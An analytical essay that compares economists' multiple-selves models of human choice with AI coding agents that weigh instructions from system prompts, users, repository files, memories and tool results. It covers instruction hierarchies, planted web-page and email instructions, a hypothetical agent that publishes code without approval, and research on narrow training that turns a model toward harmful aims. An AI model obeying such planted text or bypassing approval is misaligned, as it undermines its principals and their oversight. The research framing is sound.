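# Multiple-selves models of human choice and AI agents with several instruction sources: where the analogy fails

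## Human multiple-selves models and the instruction sources of an AI agent

A multiple-selves model explains one person's choices as the outcome of several selves, each with its own preferences. Economists and psychologists use such models for behaviour that makes little sense if a person has one settled set of aims, such as that of a smoker who throws away a pack of cigarettes and buys another an hour later, or an employee who means to save and never does. The same models seem to apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as editing files or searching the web, and it receives instructions from several sources. The company behind the product writes some, the user writes others, and more come from files, web pages and notes from earlier sessions. When these instructions conflict, the agent's behaviour can look as inconsistent as the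 smoker's.

### People who plan to save and then spend

A worker plans in January to save part of the March salary, but spends it when March comes. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) describes a simple version of this reversal. Some people choose a smaller quantity today over a larger one tomorrow, but choose the larger one when the same two quantities are offered a year from now and a year and a day from now. A single chooser who discounted the future by the same fraction for each day of delay would make the same choice both times, because the larger quantity comes one day after the smaller in both offers.

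Some multiple-selves models divide the person by date. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz studied plans that people later abandon, treating the individual at each date as a separate decision-maker with a separate view of the future. David Laibson took up the idea in the 1990s with present-biased discounting, in which each period's self gives extra weight to its own present. These selves exist one after another, and each controls choice in its own period. The January self would like the March salary saved, but the March self decides what to do with it. The January self can only restrict that decision beforehand, for example by arranging for the money to go into an account that charges for early withdrawal.

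Contemporaneous selves, by contrast, exist in the same period and compete over one choice. The best-known early version is the planner–doer model, introduced in Shefrin and Thaler's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (a 1977 working paper, published in a journal in 1981). The planner cares about consumption over a whole lifetime, while each doer lives for one period and cares only about consumption in that period. Because the doers do the spending, the planner has to work through them. It can make a doer feel guilty about overspending, or it can limit what the doer is able to spend, through a pension deduction or a household rule against borrowing. Shefrin and Thaler compared this arrangement to a firm in which an owner tries to get a manager with different interests to act as the owner wants.

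Fudenberg and Levine made this arrangement precise. Their model has one patient long-run self and a new short-run self in each period. All the selves have the same preferences within a period and differ only over the future, which the short-run selves ignore completely. Both pairs of economists quote McIntosh's 1969 remark that self-control is a paradox unless the psyche contains more than one "energy system".

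Each period is a game with two moves. The long-run self moves first and chooses a self-control action, *r*, where *r* = 0 means no self-control. This action changes the short-run self's utility function, the numerical ranking it gives its options, so spending everything may no longer rank highest. The short-run self observes *r* and then chooses how much to spend, *a*. Only *a* affects the outside world. Any *r* other than zero lowers utility for both selves, and this loss is the cost of self-control. The long-run self has to decide again every period how much control to exert.

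An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the puzzle. Suppose spending the whole salary brings 10 units of pleasure today and nothing later, while saving part of it brings 6 today and 5 later, with the 5 already discounted for delay. If self-control took no effort, the person would save, since 11 is more than 10. Now suppose the effort of self-control subtracts half of the pleasure forgone today, which is half of 10 − 6, or 2 units. Saving is then worth 9, and the person spends. If the person instead makes the same choice a year in advance, today's short-run self gets nothing from either option. The long-run self can then have it sign up for a savings plan with practically no effort, so saving is again worth 11 against 10. The same person, with the same tastes, can therefore spend the whole salary in March and sign up in January for next year's savings plan.

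The model also accounts for where people keep their money. When one short-run self withdraws money from the bank and a later one spends it, the first gains nothing from withdrawing extra. Fudenberg and Levine show that savings in this case are the same as if self-control took no effort. A small enough cash windfall, however, goes directly to the self who can spend it, and that self spends all of it.

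A game between many selves sounds harder to solve than an ordinary decision, but this one is not, and the reason matters for any attempt to borrow the model. Each short-run self plays once and cares only about its own period. It has no need to guess what anyone will do later, so for every *r* its response is predictable. The long-run self can therefore obtain any act it likes, at a price, by finding the cheapest *r* that makes that act the short-run self's best choice. Write *y* for the person's current situation, such as their wealth, and *u*(*y*, *r*, *a*) for the utility of an act. The price of act *a* is then

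C(y, a) = u(y, 0, a) − the highest u(y, r, a) among those r that make a the short-run self's best choice.

The price is zero for whatever the short-run self would have done anyway and positive for everything else. Once this price is known, *r* can drop out of the problem. The long-run self simply picks acts to maximise

Σ δᵗ⁻¹ E[ u(yₜ, 0, aₜ) − C(yₜ, aₜ) ],

the expected sum over all periods of utility minus the price of self-control, where δ is the factor by which it marks down each further period. This is the content of the paper's first theorem. Given that self-control is costly, that enough of it can produce any act, and two technical conditions on continuity and ties, every equilibrium of the game in which the short-run selves always respond optimally matches a solution of this single optimisation problem, and every solution matches such an equilibrium.

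Models with one self per period lack this shortcut. Each self has to forecast what its successors will do, and different forecasts can sustain different patterns of behaviour. In standard economic applications, these models may therefore allow several outcomes where the dual-self model allows one. But if the dual-self game is equivalent to one optimisation, behaviour alone gives no reason to count two selves rather than one chooser with a taste for giving in. Fudenberg and Levine call the language of selves suggestive and acknowledge that their model describes a single self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems. They cite brain-scanning studies that link impulsive and planned behaviour to different regions, but describe the match between their model and the brain as crude.

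In a more recent model, all the selves are present at the same time. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) describes a game in which a central self, Ego, divides a budget between two others. Cold takes the broad view, and Hot cares more for a temptation good such as chocolate. Hot and Cold then buy goods simultaneously. Since they share a body, each benefits from whatever either one buys. Ego does not value goods in themselves. Its payoff is a weighted average of the utilities of Hot and Cold, where a payoff is what a player gains or loses from an outcome by that player's own standard. This average is an example of an aggregation rule, which turns the preferences or demands of several parts into one choice.

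When Ego divides the budget between them, Hot and Cold move to opposite extremes, although the economists admit they half expected the two to meet in the middle. In their worked example, Hot would spend 70 percent of the budget on the temptation good if given all of it, and Cold would spend 40 percent. Ego does best by giving Cold between 30 and 60 percent of the money. At any such division, Hot buys only the temptation good and Cold buys none of it. The compromise appears only in their combined purchases, a mixture that is neither self's favourite.

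The selves are successive in only some of these models, so succession only partly distinguishes human selves from a machine. In the models of Strotz and Laibson, the selves follow one another. In the planner–doer and dual-self models, the short-lived selves also follow one another, but each shares its period with a planner that persists. Hot, Cold and Ego all coexist. Other variants differ in how much control the patient self has. Fudenberg and Levine mention two in which it is in charge only some of the time, and Liu and colleagues describe Bénabou and Pycia's planner, whose instructions the doer may disregard. Liu and colleagues also cite empirical research on grocery purchases, in which the share of healthy food falls from January to December. That research models the decline with a healthy self and an unhealthy self whose weights drift over the year.

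### One request through a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to correct the due dates on a firm's invoices and publish the fix tonight. By the time the agent edits a file, it has received directions from at least five places, each of which is called an instruction source. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output.

The system prompt usually comes first. The company that sells the coding agent wrote it in advance, and the programmer may never see it. It lists the tools the agent can use and sets some limits, including a ban on publishing code without a person's approval. A repository file comes next. The programmer's colleagues keep this page of directions for AI agents in the same folder as the code, and they ask for the full set of tests to be run before any change. The product may also load a note saved from an earlier session. This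 one records that the programmer prefers to skip the slow tests, which was true on a deadline day last week. The user message follows, with the request itself.

The fifth source, tool results, appears only once work has begun. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains how these results reach the model. To use a tool, the model generates a message addressed to it. The tool's response becomes a new message at the end of the conversation, labelled as coming from a tool, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model signals that its turn is over. In the invoice case, one tool result is the report from a failed test, which shows where the fault lies. Another is a web page on which a stranger with a similar problem recommends deleting the settings file first.

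All of this text must be in the context to affect what the model does next. The application supplies the labels that mark who is speaking. In the format OpenAI describes, the model does not generate these labels, and developers may insert messages labelled as the model's own that it never produced. The context also has a limited length. In long ChatGPT conversations, the software cuts older material, favouring what is newest and most relevant, and the user may not know which parts are still in the context. An instruction that has been cut no longer has any direct effect, however firmly it was given.

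An agent of this kind is a composite agent, meaning that its behaviour depends jointly on a trained model and several instruction sources. Some of the instructions come from principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf the agent acts. The programmer and the company that wrote the system prompt are principals, but the stranger on the web page is not, even though the stranger's words are also in the context.

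### Which source should prevail

In the invoice case, the programmer wants the fix published tonight but the company requires approval, and the colleagues want every test run but the note favours skipping some. Developers of language models handle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, a trained or declared ranking of sources that determines which should prevail. The term is usually traced to a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that Wallace's group trained models on artificial examples of conflict so that higher-priority instructions would override lower-priority ones. A simple example of a conflict is a system prompt that requires answers in English and a user who asks for French.

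The Model Spec is the declared kind of hierarchy. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company gives the reason for having one: instructions come from OpenAI, from developers and from users, and they can conflict. The October 2025 edition of the Spec sets out a "chain of command" with these levels, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. Root: rules in the Spec itself that no message can override.
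2. System: rules that OpenAI sets, either in the Spec or through system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on OpenAI's models.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: OpenAI's weakest defaults, which a user or developer can displace merely by implication. A request to talk like a realistic pirate displaces the default against swearing.
6. No authority: tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text or images inside anyone's message.

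The model is supposed to gather every instruction that might be relevant to the request and then discard those that do not apply. An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher-level one, if a later message at the same level replaces it, or if it looks like a mistake. When two root-level principles conflict, the model should do nothing by default.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a reorganisation of the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged the chain of command, which ranks instruction sources, fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. However, the requirement to control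 and communicate side effects moved from root to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new section on memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results, according to the German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Preferences that the model infers from such material must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one. The model also should not store a one-off request as a standing preference unless the user says it is one. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying when the recipient's bank details have changed.

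In the invoice example, if the seller of the coding agent is an outside firm using OpenAI's models, its system prompt counts as a developer message. Under the ranking, its ban on unapproved publishing therefore outranks the programmer's wish to publish tonight, and the agent should prepare the fix and ask for approval. The stranger's advice to delete the settings file has no authority. The test report has none either, but the model can still use it as evidence of where the fault is. The saved note about skipping the slow tests is weak because that request was a response to last week's deadline. If the programmer now asks for every test, the agent should follow the new request.

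The repository file is hard to classify because the Spec bases a text's authority on the message in which it arrives. The same directions from the programmer's colleagues can therefore carry different weight in different products. If the software pastes the file into a developer message as plain text, its directions rank above the programmer's own. If the agent opens the file with a tool, the directions have no authority unless someone higher up has granted it, for instance through a line in the system prompt telling the agent to follow the project's instruction file.

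Rank does not correspond to authorship at the top of the list either. OpenAI writes both the root rules, which nobody can override, and the guidelines, which a user can override with a hint. The number of levels in the hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to the number of parties involved. Ego takes a weighted average of competing demands, but in the hierarchy, when two instructions truly conflict, the higher one prevails entirely, however strongly the lower one is worded. Still, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can alter, with firm limits only where people need protection.

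A declared ranking describes how a model ought to behave. OpenAI concedes, as Constantin also notes, that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Zeng and colleagues tested three openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families and found that they obeyed the privileged instruction in only 4 to 18 percent of cases when a user instruction contradicted it. Those models are older and mostly small, so the figures don't show how the best current agents behave. They do show that a model's behaviour can differ greatly from its declared ranking, so the ranking it follows in practice has to be measured.

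### Where the two cases differ

A coding agent resembles a person with a planner and a doer in that conflicting demands produce a single stream of behaviour. The two differ in timing, in payoffs and in who chooses the parts, and the human models rely on all three to some degree. The difference in timing is the least clear-cut, since many human selves also coexist, and since people write an agent's instructions at different times even though the model reads them together. The difference in payoffs is deeper. The March self enjoys what it buys, but when an agent follows a system prompt, only the people behind the text can gain or lose. An economist may decide how many selves to put in a model, but a passer-by cannot add a self to the person being modelled, whereas anybody who can edit a web page that the agent will read can add an instruction source.

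| | Human multiple-selves models | AI agent with several instruction sources |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | One self per period in Strotz and Laibson; a lasting planner beside short-lived doers in others; all selves together in the Ego, Hot and Cold model | People write the sources at different times, but the model reads them together in one context |
| Payoffs | Each self gains or loses by its own standard | The texts have no payoffs; their authors and the agent's principals may |
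| Who chooses the parts | The selves belong to the person, and the theorist decides how many to model | The AI company, the developer and the user choose some; outsiders choose others through files and web pages |

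## The view that competing sources can be modelled as selves

Unlike a system prompt, the planner and the doer have tastes of their own, as do Hot and Cold. But much of choice theory doesn't require selves with tastes. It starts from a record of someone's choices and looks for a few rankings that would have produced those choices when combined by a fixed aggregation rule. The rankings need not follow one another in time, and nobody has to feel anything about them. They are selves only in the sense that the person chooses as if several parties were making the decision together. An AI agent also leaves a record of choices, and its instructions often amount to rankings of its possible actions, which on this view is enough for the analogy to hold.

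### Majorities inside one chooser

The mathematician Kenneth May gave an early version of the argument. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, held that utility theory cannot describe people whose preferences run in circles, and offered a framework that predicts circles when people judge options by many criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe an experiment in which May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage candidates:

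| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. A student who goes by the majority of the three criteria will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Seventeen students made these three choices, and none made the three opposite choices. If the circular choices had been careless mistakes, about half should have run the other way. The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them by intelligence alone, so majority rule was far from universal even in a problem designed to elicit it.

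The same arithmetic applies to a coding agent that has three ways to test the invoice fix. Plan *a* runs half the tests on the programmer's laptop, which is free but slow. Plan *b* runs a small sample on one rented server, which is quick and fairly cheap. Plan *c* runs every test on many rented servers, which is expensive and takes a moderate time. In the system prompt, the company asks for low cost, so its ranking is *a-b-c*. The programmer asks for speed, which gives *b-c-a*. In the repository file, the colleagues ask for thoroughness, which gives *c-a-b*. Under majority rule the agent picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, even though each ranking is consistent.

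Now give the sources unequal weights *w*(system), *w*(user) and *w*(file), which add up to 1, and let the agent prefer one plan to another when more than half the weight is behind it. Then

- *a* beats *b* if *w*(system) + *w*(file) > ½, which means *w*(user) < ½;
- *b* beats *c* if *w*(system) + *w*(user) > ½, which means *w*(file) < ½;
- *c* beats *a* if *w*(user) + *w*(file) > ½, which means *w*(system) < ½.

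The cycle therefore occurs only when every source has less than half the weight. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the agent's choices are circular. If the system prompt's weight rises to 0.6, *a* beats *c* and the agent follows the company's order, *a-b-c*. The model therefore makes a testable prediction rather than only redescribing the agent's choices. If developers train an agent to give increasing weight to the system prompt, its circular choices should stop once that weight passes one half.

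A cycle also makes the outcome depend on the order of comparison, as Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out for human choosers. Two runs of an agent with the same instructions can therefore end with different plans. If the agent first compares *a* with *b*, it keeps *a*, then drops it for *c*. If it starts with *a* and *c* instead, it keeps *c*, then drops it for *b*.

One of Bar-Hillel and Margalit's examples is especially close to the situation of an AI agent. A person who knows nothing about computers wants to buy one and has only the rankings in several consumer magazines to go on. Following the majority is an obvious way to combine the rankings, but it can give the buyer cyclic preferences even if each magazine's ranking is consistent. The competing rankings come from printed texts, and the buyer is still a single person.

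### How many rankings, and in what order

Majority rule is only one way to combine rankings. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked what several rankings can explain if an observer knows nothing about how they combine. The observer has a record of what a person chooses from every possible menu drawn from *N* options. A set of rankings explains the record if each choice is the best item on its menu according to at least one of them. In their example, from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken over steak, but orders steak when the menu also has frog's legs. No single ranking can explain both choices, since adding frog's legs should not change whether chicken ranks above steak. Two rankings can, one for restaurants that serve frog's legs, which presumably cook steak well, and one for other restaurants.

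A problem with this model is that enough rankings can explain any pattern of choice. If each of the *N* options is at the top of one ranking, every possible choice is the best by some ranking. Kalai and colleagues prove that *N* − 1 rankings always suffice, and that the share of possible records that need fewer approaches zero as *N* grows. They therefore judge an explanation by the number of rankings it uses. A single ranking is ordinary rationality, and the explanation becomes less meaningful as the number rises. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, say outright that the model is not testable, since it admits every pattern of choice. Later researchers, including Ambrus and Rozen in *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, try to limit how many selves a given amount of irrationality can require.

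This difficulty is smaller in one respect with an AI agent. An observer of the diner has to infer the rankings from the orders, but an experimenter can read an agent's instructions before it makes any choice, delete one and run the same task again. The number of sources is then known, so nobody can add a self afterwards to make the model fit.

Knowing the sources does not settle the rule that combines them, however. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi (2026), in *Choice via Dual Ownership*, study a chooser with two preferences, each of which "owns" some menus, meaning that it alone determines the choice from them. They leave open whether an owner is a person, a self or just a criterion. They also construct a chooser who applies two criteria in sequence, but whose choices would take three owners to explain. The number of selves an observer counts therefore depends on the rule the observer assumes.

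The sequential rule resembles an instruction hierarchy. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) describe a commuter who compares three routes by traffic first and then by length. Route B has less traffic than route C, but the commuter cannot compare the traffic on any other pair. C is the shortest route and B the longest. With A and B open, the commuter takes A because it is shorter. With B and C open, traffic rules out C, so the commuter takes B. With A and C open, the commuter takes C, also because it is shorter. These choices form another cycle, using only two criteria. When all three routes are open, traffic rules out C and the commuter takes A, which is shorter than B.

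The same model applies to an AI agent if the system prompt replaces traffic and the user's request replaces length. Suppose the company's only relevant rule is to prefer its own server to an outside one, and the user wants the fastest test. The outside server is fastest, then the laptop, then the company's server. An agent that obeys the company first and the user second will choose the laptop over the company's server, the company's server over the outside one, and the outside server over the laptop. Its choices form a cycle even though it followed the hierarchy each time. This can happen only because the company's rule leaves some pairs unranked, as Manzini and Mariotti note of their general model. Real system prompts nearly always leave some pairs unranked too.

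Unlike the model of Kalai and colleagues, this one rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose the commuter takes B whenever only B and one other route are open, but takes A when all three are. No two fixed criteria, in either order, can produce that pattern, because neither A nor C can eliminate B at either stage. Manzini and Mariotti prove that a record of choices fits their two-step model exactly when it passes two tests. First, an option chosen from each of two menus must also be chosen when the menus are merged. Second, if somebody picks steak when the only other option is fish, and picks steak again from a longer menu that includes both, they must not pick fish from any menu that includes both and takes its other options from the longer menu.

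Manzini and Mariotti say only that the person chooses as if going through two rounds of elimination. Their formal claim is about behaviour, so it can apply to choosers whose inner lives we can't examine. They mention an experiment by Waite in which gray jays could fetch one raisin from a short tube, two from a longer one or three from the longest. Every bird preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one to three.

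### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a chooser that, unlike the earlier ones, often refuses to trade. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. But it will not trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. An indifferent chooser would accept free swaps in either direction, so this one is not indifferent. No ordinary utility function over pizzas fits these choices, because equal values for the two toppings would mean indifference, and unequal values would make the chooser accept one of the trades.

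Wentworth explains the behaviour with a committee of two. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and either can veto a trade. Give each pizza a pair of scores, with the pepperoni member's first:

- plain cheese (0, 0)
- pepperoni (1, 0)
- mushroom (0, 1)
- both toppings (1, 1)

The committee accepts a trade only if neither score falls. It will move from plain cheese to anything else, and from either single topping to both. A trade from pepperoni to mushroom would lower the first score from 1 to 0, so the pepperoni member blocks it, and the mushroom member blocks the reverse. A trader cannot drain the committee's money by charging a fee for each swap. To keep collecting fees, the trader would have to return the committee to the pizza it started with, and any such cycle includes a swap that removes a topping, which a member will block.

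The essay then shows more generally that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, including preferences with gaps, as long as they contain no cycle. The smallest such committee has as many members as the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is the number of separate scores needed so that one option is preferred to another exactly when it is higher on all of them. The pizza example needs two members. The result depends largely on each member having a veto, and a committee that decided by majority would behave quite differently.

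A coding agent might resemble this committee when the programmer asks for fast code and the repository file specifies readable code. It would leave either a fast but obscure function or a slow but readable one unchanged, so the result would depend on which was there at the start. The Model Spec's default of doing nothing when root-level principles conflict works the same way.

Wentworth later questioned the committee model. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, gives an example in which the two members both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can get from mushroom to pepperoni only through anchovy. Each would veto one of the two steps, so they sign a contract in advance to give up one veto each, and both expect to gain. Members who can make enough such deals begin to act like a single chooser with a complete set of preferences. This objection is weaker for instruction sources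 than for people, because a system prompt and a repository file cannot negotiate, and the people who wrote them could but usually never meet.

### Wholes and parts that are both agents

All of these models turn rankings into a choice, so the parts and the whole are different sorts of thing. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit calls for mathematics in which they are the same sort of thing. Kulveit's examples include corporations made up of departments and states made up of citizens, where attributing beliefs and goals to both levels is useful. A theory in which agents vote and produce a "contract" would not be enough, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also be able to describe a conflict between levels, or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts. Kulveit compares the lack of such a theory to the state of thinking about conflict and cooperation before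 game theory.

A reviewer of the essay suggested a toy model in which two agents can each have intentions that the pair lacks. Each agent chooses heads, tails or a fair coin flip. A choice counts as intended if some combination of beliefs and goals makes it the single best one available. If both agents flip, each may be trying to avoid being outguessed by the other, so each flip can be intended. But together they produce an even mixture of four outcomes, and no goal makes an even mixture better than the best outcome in it, so the pair's combined choice is not intended. A composite agent might be the reverse case, in which it helps to attribute goals to the whole but not to a paragraph in its system prompt.

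Kulveit applies the idea to AI, but to parts that form during training, such as one that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness. May, Bar-Hillel and Margalit, and Manzini and Mariotti wrote mainly about people. Kalai and colleagues and Bhardwaj and LiCalzi wrote about choosers in the abstract, and Wentworth about humans, markets and idealised agents. None of them proposed treating a system prompt, a user message and a file as selves. That proposal is a reconstruction from their models, so its failures should not count against their work.

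### Predictions for AI agents

The reconstruction gives four predictions:

1. **Inconsistency appears where sources disagree.** If an agent's choices run in circles, or change with the order of comparison or the starting point, this should happen on tasks where its instructions conflict.
2. **It vanishes where they agree.** If every source ranks plan *a* above plan *b*, the agent should choose *a*, whether it goes by majority, by a fixed order of criteria or by veto.
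3. **Source strengths are stable.** A source strength is a number estimated from behaviour that says how often one source prevails over others. Strengths measured in some conflicts should forecast the results of different ones.
4. **A dominant source ends majority cycles.** Once one source has more than half the weight, the agent's choices should follow that source's ranking.

Suppose each source has a fixed strength, and its chance of prevailing in a conflict between two sources is its share of their combined strength. If the system prompt prevails over the user in three conflicts out of four, and the user prevails over the repository file in two out of three, then strengths of 6 for the system prompt, 2 for the user and 1 for the file fit both results. The system prompt should then prevail over the file in six conflicts out of seven. If it prevailed in only half of them, no fixed set of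 strengths would fit all three results under this rule. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests predictions of this kind with up to five conflicting instructions.

The prediction about agreement needs a control. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent can answer a single instruction differently when it is repeated. Experimenters would need to measure that variation first and then see how much a conflicting source adds.

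The strengths probably have to be estimated separately for each model. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 41 kinds of conflict over matters such as language, format and tone. They compared how often each model followed the system message with what it did when both instructions arrived through the same channel. Three models gave the system message extra authority, but three others followed it less often than expected from their same-channel behaviour. Strengths could still be stable within one model, but a figure estimated for one model cannot be carried over to another.

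There is better evidence of stable rankings for facts than for instructions. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting statements about invented people, places and products, attributed to invented governments, newspapers, private individuals or social media users. In every model, preferences among the four source types formed a consistent order without cycles, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. However, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. A majority model can account for this if each repetition counts as another vote, but then the votes belong to the statements in the context, and an outsider who can add text can add votes.

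## The view that the agent is one system reading several texts

A person who means to save money but also wants to spend it has conflicting preferences, but that doesn't mean the person contains two choosers. Some forms of psychotherapy do divide the mind into parts. In internal family systems therapy, "managers" keep painful thoughts out of awareness and "firefighters" limit the distress when such thoughts get through. Many people find it helpful to think about these parts, though speaking as "my ambitious side" may only help them notice wishes that stronger ones usually obscure. A single mind with conflicting preferences would also waver, and would choose differently as circumstances made one preference or another more noticeable. If this accounts for the behaviour, the extra choosers add nothing to the explanation.

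That argument concerns people. It is harder to resist in the case of an AI agent, because only the trained model does any choosing, and a system prompt or a repository file is just text that the model takes in. To treat the sources as if they were selves, a theorist writes the agent's behaviour as

choice = F(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ),

where Rᵢ is the ranking that source *i* supplies and F is the aggregation rule. The one-system view claims only that

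choice = f(context),

where f is the trained model. Apart from the randomness in how a model picks its words, the second equation holds for every language model. The first adds an assumption, which is that each source fixes its own ranking before anything combines it with the others.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give an example that casts doubt on this assumption. A system prompt forbids an agent to share project details outside the firm. A tool then returns an email in which an outsider asks when the next model will be released. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the email is just content to summarize. If the user has asked the agent to answer new emails, the same email serves as an instruction to reply with the date, which conflicts with the ban. Kariyappa and Suh therefore define the instruction in a message as a function of the message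 and the whole context. A defender of as-if selves could answer that the user's request supplies the ranking and the email only fills in the details. But then the sources no longer correspond one to one with the messages, and the theorist has to interpret the whole conversation before counting the sources.

### One character that reads every instruction

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, offers an account of what the single system does with all this text. A language model first learns to predict documents such as novels, news articles and forum posts. To continue a story well, it has to represent what each character believes and wants, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, which refines one character, the Assistant. Users mainly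 interact with this character. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one would those of a character in a novel, even if it is doubtful that the underlying network has any.

The formal version of the persona selection model describes a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example raises the probability of the Assistants that would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. During use, the context updates the distribution further. For example, a prompt containing a long series of exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

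*R²A* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula:

π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(τ | x, z) dz

Here *x* is the task and its context, *p* is a description of the requested persona, *z* is a persona the model might adopt, and τ is the resulting behaviour. The term *q* gives the chance of each persona, and *P* gives the chance of τ under that persona. The formula describes the model's behaviour as a whole and doesn't require separate modules for selecting a persona and acting as it.

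Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context of the invoice job leads the agent to act as a careful engineer with probability 0.9 and a reckless one with probability 0.1. The careful engineer publishes without approval 1 percent of the time, and the reckless one 80 percent. The overall chance of unapproved publishing is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 9 percent. If adding a log of earlier sessions in which the agent skipped approval raises the probability of the reckless engineer to 0.4, the chance rises to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.8, or about 33 percent. The log contains no instruction, so a rule that combines the sources' instructions would leave it out.

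On this account, the company's ban and the programmer's deadline create a problem for one character to solve, rather than competing for control of the agent. A shop assistant is in a similar position when a customer asks for something the shop's rules forbid. The texts also help determine what sort of character is reading them.

Marks and colleagues support the model with experiments on narrow training. A language model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks can begin to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This does not happen when researchers use the same code but change the prompts to request insecure code explicitly. Someone who inserts security holes unasked is probably malicious or careless, while someone who does so on request is following instructions. The same code therefore selects a different character depending on the prompt.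 *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to character traits form early in the first stage of training. Researchers can still use those early patterns to shift the behaviour of the finished model, so later training seems to draw on characters that were already there.

A prompted persona could still have an evaluating system separate from the Assistant's. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks, gave each task a score that fitted those choices, and trained a probe, a simple statistical readout of a network's internal activity, to predict the scores. With Gemma-3-27B in its default persona, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average. When the model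 was prompted to be evil, the same probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher than harmless ones. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and the probe's predictions correlated with the changes in actual choices at about 0.95.

Gilg and colleagues then steered the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. By increasing the probe's pattern for one task and decreasing it for the other, they could move Gemma from almost never choosing a task to almost always choosing it. The pattern came from the Assistant persona, but it had nearly as large an effect under six others. An instruction about taste therefore seems to alter a valuation that the model already makes, as the one-system view would predict. But the personas shared the pattern only in part. Each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained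 on, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences behind all the personas. They also prompted one persona at a time and did not test what happens when a system prompt and a user ask for different ones.

The persona selection model also describes a less unified system than the phrase "one character" suggests. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona across contexts, and they are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant explains. The possibilities they discuss range from a network that runs the Assistant like an operating system, with no aims of its own, to an alien agent that only plays the part. In between is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between personas and might pursue an aim none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. A router resembles the planner in Shefrin and Thaler's model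 more than it resembles a single reader. But the parts it controls would be personas, and there is no reason to expect one for the system prompt and another for the user.

### What a model's activity reveals about a conflict

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 conflicts and examined the activity inside some of the models. Each conflict is a pair of instructions that a model cannot follow together, such as answering in JSON, a data format, and answering in plain prose. A program checks which instruction the response follows. The researchers put each instruction alone in the system message, alone in the user message, in one of these messages with its opposite in the other, and together with its opposite in the user message. They also swapped which instruction went in which message, so that a model's general tendency to write prose would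 not look like obedience to the user. With 50 tasks and five styles of wording for each instruction, this came to 114,800 prompts per model.

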